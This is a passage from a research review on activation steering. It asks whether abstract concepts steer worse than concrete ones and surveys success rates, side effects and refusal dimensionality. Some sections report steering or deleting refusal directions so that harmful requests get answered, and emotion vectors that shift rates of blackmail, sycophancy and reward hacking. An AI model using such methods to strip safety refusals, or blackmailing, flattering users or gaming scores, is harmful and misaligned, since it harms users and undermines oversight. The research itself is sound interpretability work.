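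This intervention changes only which experts process the residual stream and how much weight each one gets, whereas adding a steering vector changes the residual stream directly. To make sure the model wasn't just repeating the words used to find the experts, the researchers used Chinese words to choose the experts and measured the probability of English words. They compared the results with those from promoting randomly chosen experts.

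Religion and money responded strongly. The probability of religious words was 7.1 times as high as with random experts, and the probability of money words was 3.6 times as high. Law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. The strength of the response didn't follow concreteness. People rated the word "religion" only 1.71 out of 5 for concreteness, yet it responded most strongly, while food, which people can see and taste, did no better than emotion.

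Neither word rarity nor the distinctiveness of a topic's vocabulary explains the order, since each had a correlation of only 0.11 with the size of the effect. Promoting the experts for nature unintentionally made religious words more likely and nature words less likely, but the number of experts two topics shared did not predict how much promoting one topic's experts raised the likelihood of the other's words. This is evidence against the step from link 3 to link 4, though only for topics and for overlap measured by shared experts.

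Even the strongest effects barely changed what the model wrote. The probability of a religious word rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 per cent, and the model wrote no more about money than it did with random experts. Format was much easier to change. When the researchers sent a colon in computer code through the experts normally used for a colon in a clock time, digits rose from 9 to 79 per cent of the characters the model wrote. Because one digit makes another more likely, steering only the first four tokens was enough to reach 60 per cent. Here a surface feature was the easier target, unlike in ASTEER.

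The results for food also seem to depend on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a technique that writes a concept into individual dimensions of the model's activations. Food was the easiest of the 12 topics to steer toward, with 15 successes in 16 trials across four models. The body was the hardest, with 7 of 16, because words about it appeared only when the steering was strong enough to break the sentence. Food and the body are both concrete, so concreteness can't explain the difference.

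### When the method is at fault

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, give the clearest reason not to blame the concept when steering fails. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts: fears, love of particular places, personas, experts in academic fields, and moods. To build a vector for fear of marriage, they asked the model what it thought of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

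Davarmanesh and colleagues then had to choose which token to record the activations from. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. Earlier work had used the same one throughout. The researchers kept the prompts and the learning algorithm the same and changed only the token. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

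| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

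Fears do slightly better than moods with the opening marker, but with the closing marker, moods are easy to steer and fears nearly impossible. Someone who used only the closing marker might explain the difference by saying that a fear of marriage is a more complicated idea than sadness.

The attention-guided method makes three choices automatically:

1. At each layer, it records the token that pays most attention to the added instruction.
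2. It replaces the yes-or-no label on each prompt with the amount of attention that token pays. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky, and the new labels allow for this.
3. It selects layers where the attention to the instruction is higher than chance would produce.

Earlier methods succeeded less than 50 per cent of the time. The new labels raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the full method reached about 95 per cent. Steering all the layers worked best in this model, so the third choice probably added little.

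Hundreds of concepts that looked impossible to steer were therefore steerable. Failure with one method shows only that the method doesn't work for that concept. To conclude that honesty is hard to steer because it is abstract, researchers would need to see steering it fail with several ways of building the vector, while concrete concepts of similar frequency and specificity succeed. ASTEER tried two ways, and Bas and Novak tried one. Some differences between groups remain when attention chooses the token, with personas at 62.7 per cent and moods at 99.0. Moods have the higher figure even though they are mental states, which are among the least concrete concepts.

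*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers another explanation, that steering fails when a concept's direction doesn't line up with the directions the model uses to turn its final activations into words. A measure of this alignment correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the largest steering effect across 24 families of concepts. By contrast, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how clearly a concept's examples were separated and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05). A comparison of abstract and concrete targets would need to match them on alignment, which none of the studies above did.

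### Steering compared with prompting

A low success rate may also mean that the model can't produce the target by any method. Comparing steering with prompting helps to separate these possibilities. The usual benchmark for this comparison is AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts at a time from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and generated 144 training examples for each concept. AxBench scores replies from 0 to 2 with the harmonic mean that Yang and colleagues later adopted. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions and measured the results on the other half, where prompting scored higher than every steering method.

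AxBench provides little evidence about dispositions, because its concepts are mostly narrow things that a writer can insert into any reply, such as a mention of a landmark. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) shows a problem with generating data for traits in the same way. The method treats the model's ordinary reply as the example without the concept, but that reply may already be sycophantic or short-sighted. When asked to choose between one chocolate cake today and two in two days, the model answered only that it could not eat cake, which does not demonstrate patience. Xu and colleagues add that steering is weakest on narrow targets, which may be why prompting did so well on AxBench.

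Newer methods have since overtaken prompting on the benchmark. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced FLAS, which replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network. The network reads a description of the concept, c, and calculates how to move the current activation, h. It does this in N steps, normally three:

h_next = h + (T / N) × v(h, t, c)

Here v is the movement the network calculates, t is how far along the process is, and T sets the overall strength. If v were always the same vector, the steps would add up to h + Tv, which is ordinary activation steering. FLAS can instead change direction between steps and steer each token differently. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, so it can steer towards a concept that wasn't in its training data. The table gives AxBench scores on new prompts for concepts that appeared in training.

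| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| HyperSteer, a network that writes one vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on examples | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

On unfamiliar concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 in the smaller model, against 0.762 for prompting. In the larger model it scored 1.113 against 1.091, a lead too small to rely on. AxBench's list of unfamiliar concepts isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew up their own list of 100 and compared their results with prompting scores from earlier work. FLAS still beat prompting in the smaller model when limited to one step, scoring 0.837.

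Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reached a similar result by imitating prompts. They ran the same reply through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a normal steering vector changes them equally at every token. Their method uses a single direction but learns how strongly to apply it at each token. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas, which are broader targets. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports another trained method that scores above prompting on AxBench.

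Prompting still outperforms steering on broader tests. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including FLAS and the one by Heyman and Vandeputte, and found that none expressed the target more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS kept only 43 per cent of its improvement when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, while prompting kept all of its own. In *RealControlBench* (2026), which includes tool use and reasoning tasks, three models followed instructions better with prompting than with any steering method tested.

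## Side effects of steering, including effects on reasoning

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others. In tests on small models, some of the largest side effects have been changes in how the model treats users and in its answers to moral and political questions. Scores on arithmetic problems that need a written solution have fallen more than scores on short reasoning questions, which have barely changed. The main studies of side effects tested only abstract targets, so they can't show whether steering concrete ones would do less damage.

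### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) used 18 datasets to measure nine areas of behaviour: refusal of harmful requests, explicit bias, implicit bias, hallucination that contradicts the prompt, hallucination of unsupported facts, social behaviour, reasoning, epistemic integrity (truthfulness, and rewording a user's opinion without changing it) and normative judgement (moral and political questions).

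One study tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three use a difference of means, and two use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The main experiments steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and each time measured the effects on all the other areas.

The benchmark has two scores. The first measures how much of the possible improvement on the target the steering achieved:

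effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, effectiveness is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent. The second score measures changes on all the datasets outside the target area:

side-effect score = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If four other datasets change by +4, −3, 0 and 0 points, the side-effect score is √(25/4) = 2.5 points. A plain average would be only 0.25 points because the rise and the fall nearly cancel.

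Siu and colleagues call the second score "entanglement", though it measures only side effects. They suggest that superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, may cause these side effects. They did not test this, and superposition would affect concrete concepts as well as abstract ones.

### Social behaviour, morality and politics

The table shows the side-effect scores in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political views, because a shift to the left or right is not clearly better or worse.

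| Area measured | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to show less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviour changed most when models refused less. They became more sycophantic and did more to keep users talking. The worst result was a fall of 76 points. These figures are fairly rough because each social measure used only about 110 prompts and GPT-4o judged the replies. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators on such judgements averaged 0.71 (Cohen's kappa).

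Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral dilemmas by up to 26 points. The effect was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen, so a model that refuses less doesn't always make worse moral judgements. Most side effects were harmful, but steering against refusal mostly improved epistemic integrity.

Steering against hallucination shifted models' political views by anywhere from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left. Steering to reduce contradictions of the prompt moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, although it reduced hallucination in both. Siu and colleagues also steered models to give more moral answers. In Llama, two methods that did this also increased bias. If shared machinery causes these side effects, it must connect different behaviours in different models.

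Refusal steering had larger side effects than steering the other targets, but it was also more effective, so the larger side effects don't show that refusal is more entangled. The two best methods achieved more than half of the possible change in refusal in Llama and Qwen, while even successful attempts to reduce bias achieved less than 20 per cent. For ACE, one of those two methods, effectiveness divided by the side-effect score was 6.0 to 9.7 for refusal, 2.0 to 4.2 for bias and −1.0 to 1.2 for hallucination. Refusal steering with ACE therefore had the smallest side effects relative to the change in its target.

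### Short reasoning questions

The reasoning results are the most relevant part of the benchmark because link 3 of the hypothesis is that abstract concepts share machinery with general reasoning. Siu and colleagues tested reasoning with 448 questions from GPQA, which covers expert-level science and other subjects, and 500 from ARC-Challenge, which covers simpler science. Reasoning changed less than every other area in the table except refusal. The changes were mostly losses, but they averaged only about one percentage point whichever target was steered.

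They also used 180 questions from LongBench v2, which asks about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They left out Gemma, which can't read texts that long, and added two smaller Qwen models. The figures below are percentages of correct answers and changes in percentage points, across all methods and targets.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
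| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | +0.9 | −6.1 | +6.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 26.1 | −0.8 | −3.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30.6 | 0.0 | −2.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 | +3.3 |

The long-text test could hardly have detected a loss of reasoning, so these results are only weak evidence against link 3. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and Llama and the smallest Qwen model scored close to that without steering, so they had almost no ability to lose. A change of 6.1 points is only 11 questions. Llama's lowest steered score, 20 per cent, is below chance and probably reflects noise.

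The short questions are a better test, but the models had to answer them with a single token, so they couldn't work through a problem step by step in writing. Siu and colleagues also rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. This filter is sensible for an engineer choosing a setting, but it removes many of the settings most likely to damage reasoning. Without it, steering refusal or hallucination often more than doubled the side effects across the benchmark.

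Other studies have found larger losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), the largest change in accuracy was below 5 percentage points in four of six models, but 8.5 and 12.3 points in the other two. One of the four scored only 22 per cent without steering, about what guessing would give, so steering had little room to lower its score.

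The side effects of steering can depend more on the method than on the target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another lowered it by about 3. The first method treated neutral text as not honest enough and steered it too strongly. The same method mostly preserved the model's abilities when the target was compassion, which is also abstract, so abstractness alone can't explain the loss.

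### Arithmetic with written solutions

The strongest evidence of damage to reasoning comes from *How Far Can You Steer?*, which tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, corrigibility and survival instinct, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, the researcher chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of the 24 chosen settings still changed the behaviour and kept all three drops within the limit when tested on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did.

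The researcher then tested the 3-point settings on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Checking only the first three benchmarks would have missed most of this loss.

The loss was larger on the task that requires more steps, as we would expect if abstract behaviours share mechanisms with reasoning. But the study used only 64 problems, so the average loss amounts to six or seven problems. Only 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction showed a clear loss, and the confidence intervals for the other 42 included zero.

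The loss on GSM8K could also have little to do with the model's ability to reason. A steered model has more chances to go wrong when it writes a long solution than when it picks a letter on a multiple-choice test. In a separate test of open-ended writing, steered Llama 3.1 sometimes never finished its reply, which would count as a wrong answer on GSM8K even if its reasoning were intact. The steered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and they tended to get worse as the added vector got larger (a correlation of 0.82). Much of the damage may therefore come from steering too strongly.

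The study's three kinds of comparison vector had almost no effect on the target behaviours, which shows that the real vectors contained something specific to those behaviours. But the researcher did not report how the comparison vectors affected GSM8K. If random vectors of the same size lowered arithmetic scores as much as the real ones did, the loss would not support link 3.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

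In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of many behaviours affects the others. Their list of 67 behaviours includes empathy, thoroughness, use of analogies and writing unit tests for code. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour.

Ong and colleagues steered each model at five strengths as it answered 96 prompts, with four replies at each strength. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. If steering thoroughness over the whole range of strengths raises the empathy score from 2.0 to 2.4, the effect of thoroughness on empathy is +0.4. The effects form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each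 measured one.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variation in the matrix that one pattern explains | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Variation in effect size explained by the measured behaviour alone | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Variation in effect size explained by the steered behaviour alone | 8% | 15% | 5% |

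Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors in a small check. The number of side effects varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation. It ranges from replies that show more initiative, give more examples and build up explanations in stages to replies that are short and punchy. Many rows of the matrix are roughly this pattern multiplied by a positive or negative number. How strongly a steered behaviour produced the pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changed reply length.

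The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, and the strongest pattern in unsteered replies explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation, so the pattern isn't just the judge giving higher scores to longer text. Steering seems to change how much the model elaborates, which affects many behaviours at once. Someone who steered a few abstract traits and saw widespread side effects might attribute them to shared reasoning processes when the vectors had mainly changed the length of the replies.

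However, about half of the significant effects remained mostly intact after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern. Effects on safety behaviours were largely separate from the pattern in the Gemma models but followed it more closely in Qwen.

The last two rows of the table also fit poorly with link 4, the claim that steering abstract concepts fails more often or has more side effects. The size of a side effect depended much more on which behaviour the researchers measured than on which one they steered. If a concept's abstractness determined how much damage was done by steering it, we might expect the steered behaviour to matter more. But all 67 behaviours are fairly abstract, which limits how much difference abstractness could make. Ong and colleagues also set the range of steering strengths separately for each vector to avoid incoherent text, which may have hidden some differences between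 the steered behaviours.

The study measures habits related to reasoning, such as checking an answer by a second method, but not whether the reasoning is correct. A model can check its work more often and still get the answer wrong. The judge's scores are also uncertain. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the researchers' target of 0.70 for only four.

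### Why cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly

Engineers often try to anticipate side effects by comparing steering vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the vectors for two behaviours have a high similarity, one might expect steering one behaviour to increase the other.

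Cosine similarity can't always predict side effects, because a pair of traits has only one similarity score, while steering each trait can affect the other in opposite ways. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found opposite effects like these in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where both effects were significant.

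Cosine similarity between the original steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 per cent. Greater similarity to the refusal vector was not associated with a larger effect on refusal, so a vector at right angles to it could still make a model refuse less.

*How Far Can You Steer?* found much the same in 1,176 tests of how steering one behaviour affects another. The correlation between vector similarity and the side effect was 0.29 when increases counted as positive and decreases as negative, but 0.04 when signs were ignored. Small angles between abstract vectors and directions involved in reasoning would therefore be weak evidence for link 3.

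### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues developed a method that allows for different effects in each direction. It needs the steering vector, but no steered replies:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from the model. Record the activations at the layer where the vector would go in and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each reply.
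2. Train a linear probe, r, for each behaviour to predict the judge's score from the activations at the later layer.
3. Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one.
4. Apply the map to the steering vector for behaviour A, and multiply the result by the probe for behaviour B:

predicted effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

A positive result predicts that steering A will increase B, and a negative one that it will reduce B. A larger number should mean a larger effect, but the method predicts only the order of the effects, not their exact size.

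An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the predicted effects can be opposite. Suppose the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71 in either order. If W doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, the vectors become (2, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose also that the probe for thoroughness is (1, −3) and the probe for uncertainty is (1, 1).

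- Effect of thoroughness on uncertainty: 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2
- Effect of uncertainty on thoroughness: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1

The method works because it uses one direction to steer a behaviour and another to detect it. Fel and colleagues describe a similar distinction between a pattern and a filter.

To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted its side effects. They included only measured behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, which left 37 to 46 behaviours. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual order of the effects.

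| Prediction method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already tested | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full method forecasts better than cosine similarity but is still far below the limit. Copying the effects of a similar vector works better than the full method, but it requires the steering experiments that forecasting is meant to avoid. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing the map's predicted change in activations with the real change helped only a little.

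The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases among the tenth of side effects it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 per cent. Cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75 per cent of cases for its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant when the researchers compared matching sets of effects.

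The forecast does not reliably identify the largest side effects. The tenth it ranked highest included only about a fifth of them. An engineer who already had results from steering other behaviours would find more by checking which behaviours usually change most.

### The missing concrete comparison

Neither Siu and colleagues nor Ong and colleagues steered concrete concepts for comparison. All the targets in SteeringSafety are abstract, including the additional target of morality. Some of the 67 behaviours have visible results, such as adding unit tests to code, but these are still habits, and none of the 67 is a concrete topic such as food or furniture. The seven behaviours in *How Far Can You Steer?* are also abstract.

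Large side effects from these targets therefore don't show that abstractness is the cause. Suppose steering a model towards honesty lowers its arithmetic score by 10 points. If steering it to write about bicycles, with an equally large change in the target, also lowers the score by 10 points, honesty has no special connection with arithmetic. A drop of only 2 points for bicycles would be some evidence that abstractness is the cause, although topics and dispositions differ in other ways too.

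Steering initiative had 36 side effects, while steering the detection of harmful intent had 9. Both concepts are abstract, so abstractness doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that offering unrequested suggestions makes replies longer on any subject, while detecting harmful intent matters for only some prompts.

Yang and colleagues may already have much of the data for a better comparison. They measured side effects for 500 concepts, including MMLU scores for all of them and scores on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, for 50. Their main results don't separate abstract concepts from concrete ones, but researchers could do this by adding people's ratings of how concrete each concept is. They would need to compare concepts that the steered model expressed equally strongly, because side effects generally grew as steering became more successful.

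Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tasks, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Because these side effects depend on the vector's direction, they can't simply be general damage. That makes them better evidence of entanglement than a falling score, but again they don't show that abstract concepts are more entangled than concrete ones.

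### Components shared with reasoning

A more direct test of link 3 would find the parts of a model that handle abstract concepts and the parts that handle concrete ones, then compare how much each set overlaps with the parts used in reasoning. No published experiment seems to do this. The nearest is a study by Roy and colleagues, who found that attention was slightly more spread out for abstract words. They suggest that researchers could locate the layers and attention heads where concreteness affects a model's computation, but did not do this themselves.

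Other studies have found components for "abstract" processing in a different sense. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies attention heads that help models follow patterns such as ABA, where the first item returns at the end, and ABB, where the second item repeats. Some of these heads represent an item mainly by its role in the pattern, so a model could use them even for concrete words, as in "spoon, apple, spoon".

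*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (2023) reports that only about a dozen of the 432 attention heads in T5-Base, an older language model, were strongly associated with abstract concepts. Here, "abstract concepts" means general patterns that a model can learn in one task and apply in another, regardless of how concrete the words are.

The heads that follow ABA patterns could still be useful for testing link 3. Researchers could steer a model towards honesty and, separately, towards bicycles, choosing strengths that change both targets equally, and measure how much each vector alters what those heads do. They could then restore the heads' normal outputs while leaving the steering on. If this restored more of the lost reasoning ability when steering towards honesty than towards bicycles, and the same held for other pairs of abstract and concrete concepts, it would be good evidence for link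 3. It would also show that the overlap causes the side effects, which comparing vectors or benchmark scores cannot do.

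## Whether one direction is enough for an abstract concept

Abstract concepts could be hard to steer because a steering vector is a single direction, while a concept such as honesty may vary along several. If so, the difficulty would be unrelated to reasoning circuits, and a method that used more directions would work better. Work on refusal gives this explanation some support, but single directions have worked well for emotions. Nobody has tested whether extra directions help abstract concepts more than concrete ones.

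### The linear representation hypothesis

Activation steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains that if d is the direction for a concept and h is an activation, the projection h · d should rise steadily as the text shows more of the concept. Under the formal definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), moving along d also makes the concept more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. A model that met both conditions would be easy to steer without side effects.

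The condition about unrelated concepts requires many dimensions. Directions at right angles don't interfere with one another, but a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives an example with three independent concepts in two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, pushing one concept up by 1 pushes each of the others down by 0.5. This crowding, called superposition, affects concrete concepts as well as abstract ones. If each concept took up five dimensions, the 4,096-dimensional space could hold only 819 concepts at right angles to one another.

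Researchers use the linear representation hypothesis in several forms, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. Evidence against one form may therefore not count against another. For steering, the important question is whether adding one vector is enough to control the concept.

### When the average direction misses the concept

Some concepts need more than one dimension. A model that represents the days of the week as a cycle, for example, needs at least two, because a straight line would put the first and last days far apart instead of next to each other. *MAxBench* (2026) lists several recent studies that propose multidimensional concepts and describes a steering method that moves activations towards a region and then adjusts them within it.

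A single vector might fail for a concept such as secrecy. Suppose a model can keep a secret either by refusing to answer or by talking at length about something else. Suppose also that the first number in its residual stream tracks how much it says, and the second tracks how guarded its tone is. Ordinary replies are at (0, 0).

| Contrast pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | (−4, 1) |
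| Changing the subject | (4, 1) |
| Both kinds together | (0, 1) |

The difference of means for the whole set is (0, 1), about 76 degrees away from the direction for each way of keeping the secret. Adding it at a strength of 1 leaves the activation 4 units from both, down from 4.1. At a strength of 4, the activation is (0, 4), which is 5 units from both and farther than where it started. The vector captures only what the two kinds of reply have in common, so the model might sound guarded while giving the password away. An engineer who kept the two directions separate could choose either one.

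A vector can still work when its concept has two parts. If the differences were (4, 1) and (1, 4), their average would be only 31 degrees from each and would probably work. Averaging can also fail for concrete concepts, since a vector for "bat" could combine flying animals with sports equipment. The best reason to expect more failures with abstract concepts is their higher semantic diversity, which may also make their contrast pairs differ more from one another.

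### Single directions for emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found useful single directions for many emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They computed each emotion's direction by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions. To reduce unrelated influences, they also removed the directions that account for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

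The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they took Tylenol, feel great and want more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector at the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how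 well each vector's activity had predicted the model's original preferences.

Bliss and hostility are abstract by most definitions, so one direction is sometimes enough for an abstract concept. But steering with emotion vectors also changed how often the model engaged in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). These would be side effects for an engineer who only wanted a more cheerful tone.

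It is also unclear how much the directions represent emotions rather than the vocabulary around them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with new stories and found that fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context, could reproduce most of the evidence from reading emotions. That finding doesn't affect the steering result.

The number of dimensions a concept needs depends on how broadly we define it. Each emotion has one vector, but these vectors differ from one another in many ways. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions accounts for the largest share of the variation, 26 per cent, and another 15 per cent is related to intensity. A single vector for "emotion" would therefore lose most of this information. "Honesty" may be a broad concept like "emotion" rather than a specific one like "bliss".

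Sofroniew and colleagues had less success with a character's lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, including when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that the model may represent a lasting state nonlinearly, or retrieve it from earlier text when needed. Keeping a secret throughout a conversation may resemble a lasting state more than a passing emotion.

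A direction can also change a model's internal representation of a concept without changing its writing much. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a test of 53 mathematical concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model. For 48 of them, adding the concept's vector increased the internal measure of that concept, but the text changed much less.

### How many directions refusal needs

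In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues built a separate vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, others incomplete questions or things the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

Yet the main effect of nearly all the vectors was refusal. At the reported strengths, most made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The vectors differed more in the style of refusal, with some producing moral objections and others brief expressions of confusion. A single direction was enough to make the models refuse, but not to limit refusals to the requests they should refuse.

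Joad and colleagues also deleted these directions and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts turned into answers. Some directions had almost no effect, and the most effective one changed 73.5 per cent of refusals in one model. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds changed 69.5 to 87.1 per cent, depending on the model. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the narrower ones may have failed because their examples covered too little of the concept. Two equally long vectors with a similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and their average is 30 degrees from each. So refusal may be closer to the case where averaging works than to the secrecy example.

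In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how many directions are needed to steer refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce a behaviour when added and suppress it when deleted. They extracted one, two, three or five main directions from the differences between contrast pairs and tested each set on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

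One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but even five could not reliably control refusal in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because an instruction says to refuse everything. Deleting the five directions failed to suppress refusal in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusal but also damaged the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's directions may be entangled with more general abilities. That is closer to the shared-machinery explanation than to the idea that one vector is too simple.

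The difference between the two kinds of refusal may also come from how the directions were built. Wang and colleagues built the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from completed replies. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that changing the token used to build a vector can make the same concept easy or nearly impossible to steer. Steering with five directions could therefore fail because the method found the wrong ones, even if five are enough for the concept. Both kinds of refusal are abstract, so abstractness can't explain why one was easier to control.

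Testing only one layer can also lead an engineer to conclude wrongly that a concept needs more than one direction. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found five families of factual concepts that a nonlinear method could read but a single vector could not steer. Steering worked better at the layers chosen using the paper's measure of alignment.

### Conceptors

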